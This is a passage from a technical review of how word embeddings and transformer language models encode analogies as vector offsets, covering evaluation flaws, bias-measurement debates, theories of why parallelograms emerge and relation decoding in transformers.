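The offset we would need is o_b = b* − b = (−0.2, 0.6, 0). Its dot product with oₐ is 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16. The two offsets have lengths of about 0.63 and 0.64, so their cosine is 0.16 / (0.63 × 0.64), or about 0.40. Their directions are somewhat similar but far from parallel.

Adding the offset gives y = (0.8, 0.2, 0.57), whose length is very close to 1. The three terms for b* add up to 0.80 + 0.16 − 0.20 = 0.76, and most of that comes from the first. The cosine of y with b is 0.80, so y is closer to the starting word than to the answer. The test counts as passed only because the rules exclude b and no other word is closer to y than b* is.

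The same algebra explains why b wins so often. For vectors of length 1, the score of b is 1 + oₐ · b. Subtracting it from the score of b* leaves

oₐ · o_b − (1 − b · b*)

which is 0.16 − 0.20 = −0.04 in the example. The right answer beats b only if the agreement between the offsets is larger than the cosine distance between b and b*. This distance equals half the squared length of o_b, so when the two offsets are equally long, the condition comes down to a cosine above 0.5.

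Real offsets are less similar to each other than that. With word2vec vectors trained on Google News, Fournier and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.295 between offsets of the same inflectional relation, and lower values for the other types. On BATS as a whole, the within-pair term was by far the largest of the three, while the offset term was small but positive for every relation. Offsets fail to leave the neighbourhood of b because their directions differ too much, not because they are too short, as Rogers and colleagues had suggested. Fournier and colleagues found that offsets are about as long as the word vectors themselves.

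### Comparing true pairs with shuffled pairs

A cosine of 0.295 is too low for the arithmetic to work, but it could still reflect a real regularity. Testing this requires comparing it with the cosine expected if there were no regularity, and zero is the wrong baseline. If all countries lie in one region of the space and all capitals in another, every offset from a country to a capital points roughly from the first region to the second, including the offset from France to Beijing.

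Similar offsets between countries and their capitals can look like strong evidence of a shared direction even when the space only distinguishes countries from capitals and doesn't connect each country to its own capital. For example, if France is at (0, 1), China at (0, −1), Paris at (5, −1) and Beijing at (5, 1), the correct offsets are (5, −2) and (5, 2), with a cosine of 0.72. The mismatched offsets, from France to Beijing and from China to Paris, are both (5, 0), so they are exactly parallel.

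Fournier and colleagues therefore defined two scores. The offset concentration score (OCS) is the mean cosine between all offsets of a relation. With N pairs, and each offset oᵢ scaled to length 1,

OCS = (1 / N(N−1)) Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ oᵢ · oⱼ

The pairing consistency score (PCS) compares the true pairs with shuffled ones:

1. Keep the first words of a relation in place and permute the second words, avoiding true pairs.
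2. Compute the cosine between every two shuffled offsets, and do the same for the true offsets.
3. Compute how well a cut-off on the cosine separates the two groups, using the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true group is higher than one from the shuffled group.
4. Repeat with 50 shuffles and take the average.

A PCS of 1 means true offsets are always closer to parallel than shuffled ones, and 0.5 means the pairing makes no difference. The France and China example would have a PCS of 0, because its shuffled offsets are closer to parallel than its true ones.

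The table gives the results for the Google News vectors. The shuffled column shows the concentration that remains when the pairs of a relation are mismatched.

| Relation type | 3CosAdd accuracy (%) | OCS, true pairs | OCS, shuffled pairs | PCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflectional | 68.6 | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.851 |
| Derivational | 15.8 | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.679 |
| Encyclopedic | 19.8 | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.559 |
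| Lexicographic | 6.3 | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.539 |

The regularity is clearly real for inflections. True offsets are closer to parallel than shuffled ones 85% of the time, and shuffling removes most of the concentration. Derivational relations are the next most regular, although 3CosAdd solves fewer of them than of the encyclopedic ones. For encyclopedic relations, shuffling removes almost none of the concentration. Pairing the first words of one encyclopedic relation with the second words of another gave an OCS of 0.260, higher than that of the real pairs. Pairs of random words had an OCS of zero, and every kind of artificial pairing had a PCS of about 0.5, as expected.

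This partly answers the critics. Fournier and colleagues agree that the arithmetic test is unsound and recommend abandoning it, along with training objectives based on it, but they disagree with the inference that the regularities were never there. The regularities they recovered are much weaker than a parallelogram would suggest, and are barely above chance for relations of meaning.

The two scores also have different implications for feature directions. If "capital city" is a feature of a word, a direction that separates capitals from countries is enough to detect it, even if the capitals are paired with the wrong countries. Pairing consistency tests the stronger idea that features are additive, so that changing one leaves the rest of the word's vector unchanged. The same step would take France to Paris and China to Beijing only if this were true.

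Different word vectors score highest when PCS replaces the analogy test. ConceptNet Numberbatch, a set of word vectors that also draws on a database of general knowledge, solved only 36.0% of the inflectional questions with 3CosAdd, far fewer than word2vec. But its PCS was the highest of the six sets compared for all four types of relation, at 0.924 for inflections and 0.674 for encyclopedic relations.

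### Programmer, homemaker and the exclusion rule

These flaws matter outside linguistics because people used analogies to show that word vectors are sexist. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) took the title of their paper, *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, from an answer that 3CosAdd gave with the Google News vectors. They warned that applications using such vectors could amplify stereotypes. For example, a search engine might rank a male computer science student's web page above an otherwise identical page with a woman's name.

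Most of their evidence did not rest on that one question. They had a program generate analogies for the pair she : he by scoring every pair of words x and y with

cos(she − he, x − y), if |x − y| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise

For vectors of length 1, the threshold requires x and y to have a cosine of at least 0.5. Ten crowdworkers judged each of the 150 analogies. At least five called the analogy appropriate in 72 cases, such as queen : king, and at least five saw a gender stereotype in 29 cases, such as nurse : surgeon.

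They also looked for a gender direction that did not depend on a single pair of words. They took ten offsets, including she − he, woman − man and daughter − son, and noted that these are not parallel, partly because "man" can mean any person and "grandfather" can be a verb. But using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, they found that one direction accounted for most of the variation, which is not the case for ten random vectors.

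The projections of occupations onto the simpler she − he offset had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowdworkers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was. The projections from word2vec and GloVe had a rank correlation of 0.81 with each other. This evidence for bias doesn't involve the exclusion rule.

Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, reran the famous analogies on the same vectors and allowed the question words as answers. The questions below are in the order a : a* :: b, but swapping a* and b would not change the arithmetic.

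| Question | Question words excluded | Question words allowed |
|---|---|---|
| man : woman :: doctor : ? | gynecologist | doctor |
| he : she :: doctor : ? | nurse | doctor |
| man : woman :: computer programmer : ? | homemaker | computer programmer |

The standard rule excluded "doctor", the unbiased answer to the first question. Nissim and colleagues argue that it is unfair to call vectors biased for not returning a word that the software excludes. The rule is harmless for king and queen, where the answer should be a new word, but many occupations have only one word for both sexes.

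The third column doesn't show that the vectors are unbiased, though. Allowing the question words as answers cut accuracy on the Google set from 74% to 21%, mostly because the method then returned b. It also gave "king" for man : woman :: king : ?. A method that nearly always returns b will give "doctor" whether or not the vectors associate doctors with men. Linzen's check would be more informative. It tests whether "nurse" is already the nearest neighbour of "doctor", and whether adding he − she instead of she − he gives a different word.

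The pair-scoring formula has its own weakness, because its answers depend on settings that have no known correct values. Bolukbasi and colleagues set the threshold to 1 and kept roughly the 50,000 most frequent words. With those settings, Nissim and colleagues got "midwife" for the first question in the table. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 gave "nurse", lowering it to 0.8 gave "doctors", and doubling the vocabulary gave "gynecologist".

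Selective reporting can distort analogy results more than any formula can. Nissim and colleagues examined a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias by Manzini and co-authors, who had accidentally run their queries the wrong way round in the first version and still found the biased answers they were looking for. In a later version, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average in the method's output. Nissim and colleagues object only to using analogies to measure bias. They accept, based on studies that use other measures, that word vectors contain human biases.

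Gender bias in word vectors may not lie along a single direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed removing it by subtracting each neutral word's component along the gender direction, but Gonen and Goldberg argued in 2019 that such methods hide the bias without removing it. If they are right, one direction can be enough to detect a feature even when the vectors also encode information about it in other directions.

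### Analogies in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept using analogies, although the criticisms are now standard. The review *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) repeats that the offset method often returns one of the question words. It also describes how Petersen and van der Plas (2023) trained models to make the offsets of analogous pairs parallel, which made the regularity a training goal rather than an unexpected result. Mahajan and colleagues included rules based on similarity alone in their comparison on BATS, much as Linzen had advised. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) places BATS word pairs in prompts to study how a transformer's middle layers represent each relation.

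Recent work supports the parallelogram as a theory of what makes an analogy good, although an earlier study found that simple similarity rules better predict the analogies people produce. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) gave the same 846 problems to six language models and had people rate how well the answers preserved the relation, on a scale from 1 to 7. Five of the six models scored higher than humans, though only by 0.08 to 0.18 points. The models' answers also fitted parallelograms in GloVe space better. This better fit and the use of rarer words predicted the higher ratings, but greater closeness to the question words did not.

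The models' advantage came from some people's poor answers and disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most frequent answers. Even among those, people preferred answers that fitted the parallelogram better. This is evidence that the offset in GloVe space carries some information about relations beyond similarity, which agrees with the pairing consistency scores. But Liu and colleagues measured the parallelograms in GloVe vectors, so these results don't show that the language models use such offsets in their own activations.

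## Why word vectors form approximate parallelograms

Word2vec and GloVe learn only from counts of which words occur near each other, yet the offsets of inflectional pairs are more alike than chance would produce. A full explanation should show what in the counts makes these offsets similar and why they are still far from parallel.

### The table that skip-gram compresses

Levy and Goldberg built their count vectors from pointwise mutual information (PMI), which for two words i and j is

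PMI(i, j) = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))]

Here P(i, j) is the share of neighbouring pairs in the text that consist of i and j, and P(i) and P(j) are the frequencies of the two words. If we would expect 2 such pairs per million by chance and the text has 16, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is log 8, or about 2.08. Unrelated words have a PMI of zero.

Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, another paper from 2014, showed that skip-gram with negative sampling is a way of compressing a table of PMI values. Write x for the dot product of the vector of word i and the context vector of word j. Per pair in the text, this dot product contributes

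P(i, j) log σ(x) + k P(i) P(j) log σ(−x)

to the training objective, where k is the number of random words per real pair. (Levy and Goldberg assumed that these words follow plain word frequencies, without the power of 3/4.) At the maximum the derivative is zero, so

P(i, j) σ(−x) = k P(i) P(j) σ(x)

Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, this gives

x = log [P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j))] − log k = PMI(i, j) − log k

In skip-gram, the best possible dot product for each pair is its PMI minus a constant. Factorising a table means writing its entries as the dot products of two sets of vectors. Skip-gram factorises the table of these values implicitly, without ever building it. GloVe explicitly factorises a table of its own, and the result is nearly the same because its adjustable constants can account for the frequencies of the individual words.

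The derivation assumes that training can set each dot product independently of the others, which would require far longer vectors than anyone uses. Levy and Goldberg's vocabulary had 189,533 words, and with k = 1 the objective was 31.4% away from its optimum for 100-dimensional vectors and 7.4% away for 1,000-dimensional ones. Short vectors can't match every entry in the table, and skip-gram puts more weight on frequent pairs. Levy and Goldberg suspected that this weighting was why it did better on analogies than an unweighted compression of the same table.

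### The ratio condition

Most explanations rely on a statement about ratios. For every context word x,

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

where p(x | king) is the probability that a neighbour of "king" is x. If "he" is four times as common near "king" as near "queen", it should also be four times as common near "man" as near "woman". For "crown", both ratios should be close to 1, even though the word is much more common near the royal pair.

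Taking logarithms turns these ratios into differences of PMI values, because log p(x | king) = PMI(x, king) + log p(x) and the term log p(x) cancels. If the condition holds exactly, then

PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen) = PMI(x, man) − PMI(x, woman)

for every x. If we use a word's entire row of the PMI table as its vector, the four words are therefore the corners of a parallelogram. The same is true of shorter vectors that reproduce the table exactly. In that case the vector king − queen − man + woman has a dot product of zero with every context vector. If the context vectors span the space, only the zero vector has this property, so king − man + woman = queen.

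This still doesn't explain why the ratios should agree, or why the parallelogram should remain when training compresses the table into a few hundred dimensions.

### Explanations from 2016 to 2019

Arora and co-authors (2016) modelled a text as a random walk through a space of meanings, in which words near the current position are the most likely to appear. They also assumed that word vectors spread evenly in all directions. From these assumptions they derived that dot products match PMI, and that deviations from the ratio condition stay small enough for analogies to work. The theory explains how analogies can work in low-dimensional vectors when the ratios are imperfect, but it assumes that the ratio condition holds approximately.

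In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) object that an even spread would make every dimension account for the same share of the PMI table, whereas in real text the shares differ widely. They also find it implausible that the "true" space of meanings would have a geometry unrelated to the ratio condition.

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018), did without a random walk. They assumed that the vectors reproduce the table exactly and asked when a set of word pairs shares one offset. Their answer uses a shifted version of PMI,

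csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y)

which has to be the same for every pair, so that king and queen are as closely associated as man and woman. As Fournier and Dunbar (2021), in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies*, point out, the theorem also requires the vectors of the four words to lie in one plane, which seems unlikely when real offsets are so far from parallel. The corners of a parallelogram always lie in one plane, so this condition assumes part of what an explanation should deliver.

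In *Analogies Explained* (2019), Allen and Hospedales claimed the first rigorous proof that analogies produce parallelograms, with explicit error terms. Their central idea is paraphrase. Two sets of words paraphrase each other if the words surrounding each set, when all its members occur together, have the same distribution. In the standard example, the text around "king" and "woman" together should resemble the text around "man" and "queen" together.

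The link to vectors follows from the definition of PMI. For each context word c, the gap

PMI(queen, c) − [PMI(king, c) + PMI(woman, c) − PMI(man, c)]

equals

log [p(c | man, queen) / p(c | king, woman)]

plus terms for how far the two words in each set depend on each other. The logarithm is called the paraphrase error, and it is zero for a perfect paraphrase. If the dependence terms are small too, the parallelogram holds in the PMI table, and it carries over to word vectors as long as they are roughly a linear function of that table. A later restatement, *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Word and Relation Representation* (2022), keeps the premise that the vectors factorise PMI.

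### Real text lacks the paraphrases

Fournier and Dunbar tested the paraphrase theory on text8, a corpus of 100 million characters from Wikipedia. They first checked the linear link between PMI and word2vec by correlating the trained vector of each of the 10,000 most frequent words with the vector predicted from the PMI table. The mean correlation was 0.64, and for "king" it was 0.83. The fit was well short of perfect, but they considered it good enough not to reject the theory's premise.

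The paraphrases did much worse. For the analogies in BATS, the larger test set introduced earlier, only 16% of the required word sets, such as "king" with "woman", occurred together within a five-word window. For the rest, the paraphrase error is undefined. Allen and Hospedales had anticipated this and limited their analysis to windows large enough to avoid it. But Fournier and Dunbar's own vectors, trained with the same five-word window, did about as well on BATS as one would expect, so a model can learn the regularities from text that lacks the paraphrases.

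Where the sets did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar ranked the true paraphrase against all sets of two words from the same 10,000, about 100 million sets. A small paraphrase error would put the true one near the top, but its average rank was between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation. The error also varied little between relations, while success on the analogy test varies a lot. Counts of three words occurring together are noisy in such a small corpus, so the exact ranks mean little, but the paraphrase errors were still far too large to explain why analogies succeed.

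This refutes paraphrase as the cause of the regularity, but it does not affect the ratio condition. Probabilities such as p(x | king) involve only two words at a time, so "king" and "woman" never have to occur together.

The details of word2vec don't seem to matter much either. *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines* (Ri, 2023) reports that a simple contrastive objective, which pulls the vectors of associated words together and pushes others apart, is enough to produce parallel offsets. The method was competitive with popular word embedding models on analogies and trained about 50 times faster. Since such a simple objective works, the regularity probably comes from the statistics of the text.

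### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues derive the ratio condition instead of assuming it. In their model a word is a list of d attributes, each with two values, +1 and −1, such as royal or not royal and female or male. Initially, every one of the 2ᵈ possible combinations is a word. Each attribute affects which words occur together, independently of the other attributes:

P(i, j) = P(i) P(j) × F₁ × F₂ × … × F_d

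The factor F_k depends only on the values that words i and j have for attribute k. If both values are equally common, F_k is 1 + s_k when the two words agree on the attribute and 1 − s_k when they differ. The number s_k lies between 0 and 1 and gives the strength of the attribute's effect. (The general version of the model allows one value to be rarer than the other.)

The ratio condition follows. "King" and "queen" differ only in gender, so all the factors except gender cancel in p(x | king) / p(x | queen). The remaining factor depends only on the gender of x, and "man" and "woman" give the same ratio. The theory therefore replaces an assumption about ratios with an assumption about independence, which is simpler and has testable consequences.

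### An example with two attributes

Let royalty have strength 0.6 and gender strength 0.2. Two words that agree on royalty get a factor of 1.6, and two that differ get 0.4. For gender the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. Multiplying them gives the ratio M(i, j) = P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) for each pair:

| | man | woman | king | queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1.92 | 1.28 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| woman | 1.28 | 1.92 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
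| king | 0.48 | 0.32 | 1.92 | 1.28 |
| queen | 0.32 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 1.92 |

The table consists of four blocks, and each block is a copy of the two-by-two gender table, multiplied by 1.6 or 0.4. Mathematicians call this a Kronecker product. It makes the table's eigenvectors easy to find. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, here one per word, that the table merely rescales when we multiply the two, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue. In the order man, woman, king, queen, the eigenvectors are:

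- (1, 1, 1, 1), with eigenvalue 4
- (−1, −1, 1, 1), which is royalty, with eigenvalue 4 × 0.6 = 2.4
- (−1, 1, −1, 1), which is gender, with eigenvalue 4 × 0.2 = 0.8
- (1, −1, −1, 1), which is royalty times gender, with eigenvalue 4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48

The best K-dimensional word vectors, in the sense of the smallest squared error, use the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. After scaling each eigenvector to length 1, we multiply its entries by the square root of its eigenvalue to get one coordinate for each word. With K = 2, "king" and "queen" have the same vector, because the gender eigenvector is missing. With K = 3, the vectors are

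- man = (1, −0.77, −0.45)
- woman = (1, −0.77, 0.45)
- king = (1, 0.77, −0.45)
- queen = (1, 0.77, 0.45)

and king − man + woman is exactly queen.

Adding a fourth dimension makes the vectors match the raw table more closely but makes the analogy worse. The fourth coordinate is 0.35 for "man" and "queen" and −0.35 for "woman" and "king", so "king" − "man" + "woman" has a fourth coordinate of −1.04, compared with 0.35 for "queen". The result is now 1.39 away from "queen" and only 1.13 away from "king".

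Taking the logarithm removes the problem, because it turns the product of factors into a sum. Writing r and g for a word's royalty and gender values, we get

log M(i, j) = −0.24 + 0.69 rᵢrⱼ + 0.20 gᵢgⱼ

For "king" and "queen", for example, this is −0.24 + 0.69 − 0.20 = 0.25, which is log 1.28. No term multiplies royalty by gender, so the fourth eigenvector now has an eigenvalue of zero. The constant is the same for all pairs of words, so it doesn't affect offsets. The other two terms give each word the vector (0.83r, 0.45g), and these vectors form an exact parallelogram.

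The same holds for any number of attributes. Every eigenvector of log M with a nonzero eigenvalue is a constant plus a weighted sum of the attributes. With d attributes there are at most d + 1 such eigenvectors, although the table has 2ᵈ rows. Analogies are therefore exact, however strong or weak the attributes are.

The raw table gives nearly exact analogies only if all the attributes are weak and about equally strong and the vectors have no more than d + 1 dimensions. Otherwise, products of strong attributes can displace weaker attributes. For instance, if two attributes have strengths of 0.9 and 0.8, the eigenvector for their product has a strength of 0.72 and comes before the eigenvector for an attribute with a strength of 0.2.

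### Noise and missing words

No real language has a word for every combination of attributes, and real counts are noisy. Korchinski and colleagues show that neither problem matters much in a large vocabulary, because each attribute affects a huge number of entries. The eigenvalues of the attributes grow in proportion to 2ᵈ, while those produced by independent random errors in the entries of log M grow only with its square root. For 12 attributes, 2ᵈ is 4,096 and its square root is 64.

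They simulated such a vocabulary, kept a random 15% of the words and added noise. This removed over 97% of the table, but analogies still worked very well once the vectors had at least 12 dimensions. Accuracy fell again with too many dimensions, because the extra eigenvectors contained only noise.

The two-valued attributes are another simplification, since most words are neither male nor female. In a variant with a neutral third value, the main directions change only by small corrections when few words are non-neutral.

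### Tests on Wikipedia

Korchinski and colleagues then built vectors for 10,000 words from co-occurrences in Wikipedia and tested them on the Google analogy set. As the model predicts, the log table gave higher accuracy than the raw one. Its accuracy levelled off as they added dimensions, and different relations became solvable at different numbers of dimensions. Because real tables contain zeros, whose logarithm is minus infinity, they added 0.01 to every ratio before taking the logarithm. Unlike the usual 3CosAdd rule, their accuracy formula doesn't exclude the question words when searching the vocabulary for the nearest word.

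More surprisingly, the attribute model predicts that analogies should still work when the training text has no sentences containing both "king" and "queen" or both "man" and "woman". Such pairs make up a tiny part of the table, and the gender of "queen" also affects how often it occurs near every other word with a gender. Chiang and co-authors (2020) removed all sentences containing such pairs from the training text, and the analogies still worked. When Korchinski and colleagues set the entries for all the pairs in a relation to zero in the Wikipedia table, accuracy barely fell.

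This result is hard to reconcile with the theory of Ethayarajh and co-authors. Their condition compares word pairs by csPMI, a measure of how closely the two words in a pair are associated, and after the deletion, calculating csPMI would involve the logarithm of zero.

The attribute model explains why the log table works better, why a few dimensions are enough, and why analogies survive noise and deletion. It assumes that attributes act independently, but the tests on Wikipedia check only the consequences of this assumption. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that the model doesn't fit words with several meanings, such as "bank", or attributes arranged in hierarchies.

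The model also fits some relations better than others. If France and Paris share all their attributes except the one that separates countries from capitals, they should have nearly the same offset as China and Beijing. But Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar found, using pairing consistency scores, that true encyclopedic pairs were barely more parallel than mismatched ones. Noise could explain this, but the model doesn't predict how noisy each relation should be.

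### Which directions training finds first

Levy and Goldberg's result leaves open which compressed version of the PMI table word2vec learns. The version with the smallest squared error, the obvious candidate, does very badly on analogies. Karkada, Simon and colleagues compared several versions in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (2025), using 200-dimensional vectors, 2 billion words of Wikipedia and a 10,000-word vocabulary that covered 53% of the Google analogies.

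| Vectors | Google analogies solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0 |
| Karkada and colleagues' simplified word2vec | 65.1 |
| Best compression of their table M* | 66.3 |
| Best compression of positive PMI | 50.6 |
| Best compression of PMI | 8.4 |

PMI fails because words that almost never occur together have enormous negative values, and minimising the squared error spends most of the available dimensions on them. The table M* avoids this. Leaving out some adjustable weights, its entries are

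M*(i, j) = 2 (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j))

For pairs that occur together about as often as chance predicts, this quantity is nearly the same as PMI. For a pair eight times as common as chance predicts, it is 1.56, compared with a PMI of 2.08, and for a pair that never occurs, it is −2 instead of minus infinity. Korchinski and colleagues' log table, which performed well, has a similar limit, because adding 0.01 stops its entries from falling below about −4.6. The advantage of logarithms therefore depends on limiting how negative the values for rare pairs can get.

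Karkada and colleagues arrived at M* by simplifying word2vec's objective. They replaced it with a polynomial approximation, used the same vector for a word in both of its roles, and chose weights that reduce the influence of common pairs. Training then amounts to fitting the dot products of the word vectors to M* with the smallest squared error, and they could solve the entire course of training with a formula. Starting from tiny random vectors, the model learns one eigenvector of M* after another, beginning with the largest eigenvalue. An eigenvector with eigenvalue λ takes a time of about

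τ = (1/λ) log (λ / s²)

where s² measures its size at the start. If s² is one millionth, an eigenvector with λ = 10 takes 1.6 units of time and one with λ = 1 takes 13.8.

The formula matched the simplified model's training on Wikipedia well, and ordinary word2vec learned similar directions in a less clear sequence. The first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography, which are common topics on Wikipedia. Directions around the hundredth were hard to interpret.

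Few analogy offsets coincide with a single one of these directions. The offsets for a relation such as went − going combine a handful of the early directions, including some that concern history and change over time. Statistically, the offsets look like random vectors that share one common component. As training adds directions, this component first stands out more clearly and then becomes hard to distinguish from noise. Relations in which it stood out more also had higher analogy scores.

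Vectors can score well on analogies even when their offsets are only weakly parallel. One reason is that the angle between japan + paris − france and "tokyo" grows with the number of dimensions, but so do the angles to all other words, so "tokyo" can remain the nearest. In Karkada and colleagues' experiments, the parallelograms became much worse with more dimensions, while accuracy often remained high.

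The theory explains which directions short vectors contain and in what order they appear. It takes the co-occurrence table as given, so it doesn't explain why a relation has a common component, but the attribute model does. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies a similar approach to models that predict the next word, and describes concepts as principal components of the statistics of the training data.

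### Attributes that vary continuously

Some attributes have more than two or three values. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, extended the approach to continuous attributes such as the time of year. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends mostly on how far apart they are in the calendar. If it depended on nothing else, moving every month forward by one would leave the table unchanged. The eigenvectors of such a table are sine and cosine waves, so a month at angle θ in the year has the coordinates

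(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

where the sizes a₁, a₂ and so on shrink for faster waves. The first two coordinates arrange the months in a circle, like the circles that Engels and colleagues found in language models, and the later ones add ripples. Historical years, which don't repeat, form an open curve instead.

Like analogies, the circle of months survives deletion. Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of one month with another from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words, leaving out "May" because it has other meanings. The 1,000-dimensional vectors still placed the months in the right order around a circle. The information comes from seasonal words such as "ski", "beach" and "hurricane", which are more common near some months than others. Adding a few highly seasonal words to the months was enough to rebuild the circle, but adding number words from "one" to "seventeen"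 was not.

The same mathematics gives parallelograms for attributes with two values and circles or curves for continuous ones. It doesn't yet cover hierarchies, such as animal, mammal and dog, which also have a regular geometry in language models.

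## Vector arithmetic inside transformer language models

Word2vec gives "bank" the same vector whether a text is about rivers or loans. A transformer also starts from a fixed vector for each word, but its layers then change that vector depending on the surrounding text. An offset such as woman − man therefore depends on the layer, the position in the text and the sentences chosen to measure it.

### The residual stream and pairs of prompts

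At each position in a text, a transformer keeps a running vector x, the residual stream. Attention blocks bring in information from other positions, and feedforward blocks process each position separately. Both kinds of block add their output o to the stream:

x_new = x + o

At the end, a matrix E turns the stream into a score for every word in the vocabulary (strictly, every token, which can be part of a word), and these scores become the probabilities of the next word. Because the blocks only add to the stream, researchers can also apply E partway through to see which word the model would predict if it stopped there. They call this early decoding, or the logit lens.

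To estimate a direction, one collects pairs of inputs that differ in one property, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". With h⁺ and h⁻ for the two activations of a pair, taken from the same layer, the direction is the average difference over n pairs:

d = (1/n) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

Subtraction cancels whatever the two inputs share but keeps any other systematic difference between them, so if the French sentences in a set are mostly about men, the "French" direction will be partly a "male" direction. Adding d to the activations while the model runs is called steering.

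A successful linear probe doesn't guarantee that such a direction exists. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a classifier can separate two classes even when the differences between matched pairs point in many directions.

Raw activations also mix different kinds of information. The activation for "boat" contains the word's meaning, its first letter, the fact that it is in lower case and its resemblance to "coat". *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* gives this as the reason word2vec-style arithmetic on activations works only in a subspace for meaning. For questions about spelling, such as a word's first letter, a different subspace worked much better than the raw activations.

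### Adding a relation vector

Transformers may also perform this kind of arithmetic themselves. *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) tracks the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium, a 24-layer model from 2019, as the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" after one solved example. Decoding the stream into words after each layer gave nonsense in the first half of the network. The top word was then "Poland" for several layers, until it switched to "Warsaw" at layer 19 and remained so. Larger models, up to the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM, went through similar stages.

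The switch happened when the feedforward block of layer 19 added its output. If x̃ is the stream just before that addition, then

x̃ (Poland) + o_city = x (Warsaw)

Merullo and colleagues tested whether the same o_city vector would also turn "China" into "Beijing". They saved the vector from a single prompt and used it to replace the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23 on a new input, a meaningless repeating pattern such as "table mug free China table mug free". This pattern makes the model predict "China" without any hint about capital cities. They did the same with vectors for capitalising a word and for the past tense.

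The correct capital city rose on average from about 10th to about 3rd place among the model's predictions. It came first in 21.3% of cases, compared with 53.5% for capitalised words and 7.8% for past tenses. These scores are lower than those on word analogies, but the test is stricter because the answer can be any word in the model's vocabulary, including the input word. When the intervention failed, the top prediction was usually still the input word, much as 3CosAdd returns b when b is not excluded. The capitalisation vector does behave like a direction, since subtracting it turned capitalised words into lower case.

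However, the vector may not encode the link between each country and its capital. If o_city means only "a capital city", adding it to a vector that already represents China could favour Beijing because Beijing is the capital most similar to China. One error fits this explanation, since adding the vector produced Vienna as the capital of Armenia.

Merullo and colleagues also measured when models depend on feedforward blocks. In one task, the model had to name an object's colour, either as written in the prompt ("brown") or with a capital letter ("Brown"). Removing 24 feedforward blocks from BLOOM cut accuracy by 17% when the answer could be copied and by 73% when it had to be capitalised. Attention is enough for copying, so adding relation vectors is at most one of several mechanisms that models use.

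Only capitalisation transferred well to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters; the effects for capital cities and past tenses were weaker. The mechanism also appeared only for one-to-one relations, where each input has its own answer.

### From an added vector to an affine map

As with American cities and their states, a fixed offset can't fit a many-to-one relation exactly. Suppose a musician's vector has one coordinate for instrument and one for birthplace, and two trumpeters are at (1, 2) and (1, −3). Whatever vector we add to both, they stay 5 apart, so they can't both equal the vector for "trumpet". A matrix that keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero maps both to (1, 0).

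Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, therefore looked for an affine map, a matrix multiplication followed by an addition. Let s be the activation at the last token of the subject ("Miles Davis") in some middle layer, and o the final activation from which the model predicts the object ("trumpet"). The real computation from s to o, written F, passes through many nonlinear layers. Near an example s₀, it is approximately

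F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b

where W is the Jacobian, the table of how much each coordinate of o changes when one nudges each coordinate of s. Hernandez and colleagues averaged W and b over eight examples of a relation. Since the result understated how much o changes, they also multiplied W by a constant β greater than 1, which gives

o ≈ βWs + b

The method derives the map from the model itself, without training a probe, and tests whether the map gives the same answer as the model on new subjects.

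They tested this on GPT-J with 47 relations and over 10,000 facts, scoring only facts that the model got right. For 48% of the relations, the map agreed with the model for most subjects. Agreement fell in every category of relation when they replaced W with an added vector, or when they used the subject's vector from before the early layers had processed it. This is consistent with the result from Merullo and colleagues, because their vector acts late, when the stream already represents little besides "Poland", whereas the activation at "Miles Davis" contains many facts and the matrix has to select one.

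For other relations, every linear method did poorly. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no map reproduced more than 6% of its answers. The relations with the worst results were mostly those whose answers are names of people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that these relations may have too many possible answers to encode linearly in a single layer.

To check that the model uses the information, they ran the map backwards. If o = Ws + b, then changing the answer from o to o′ requires the edit

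Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

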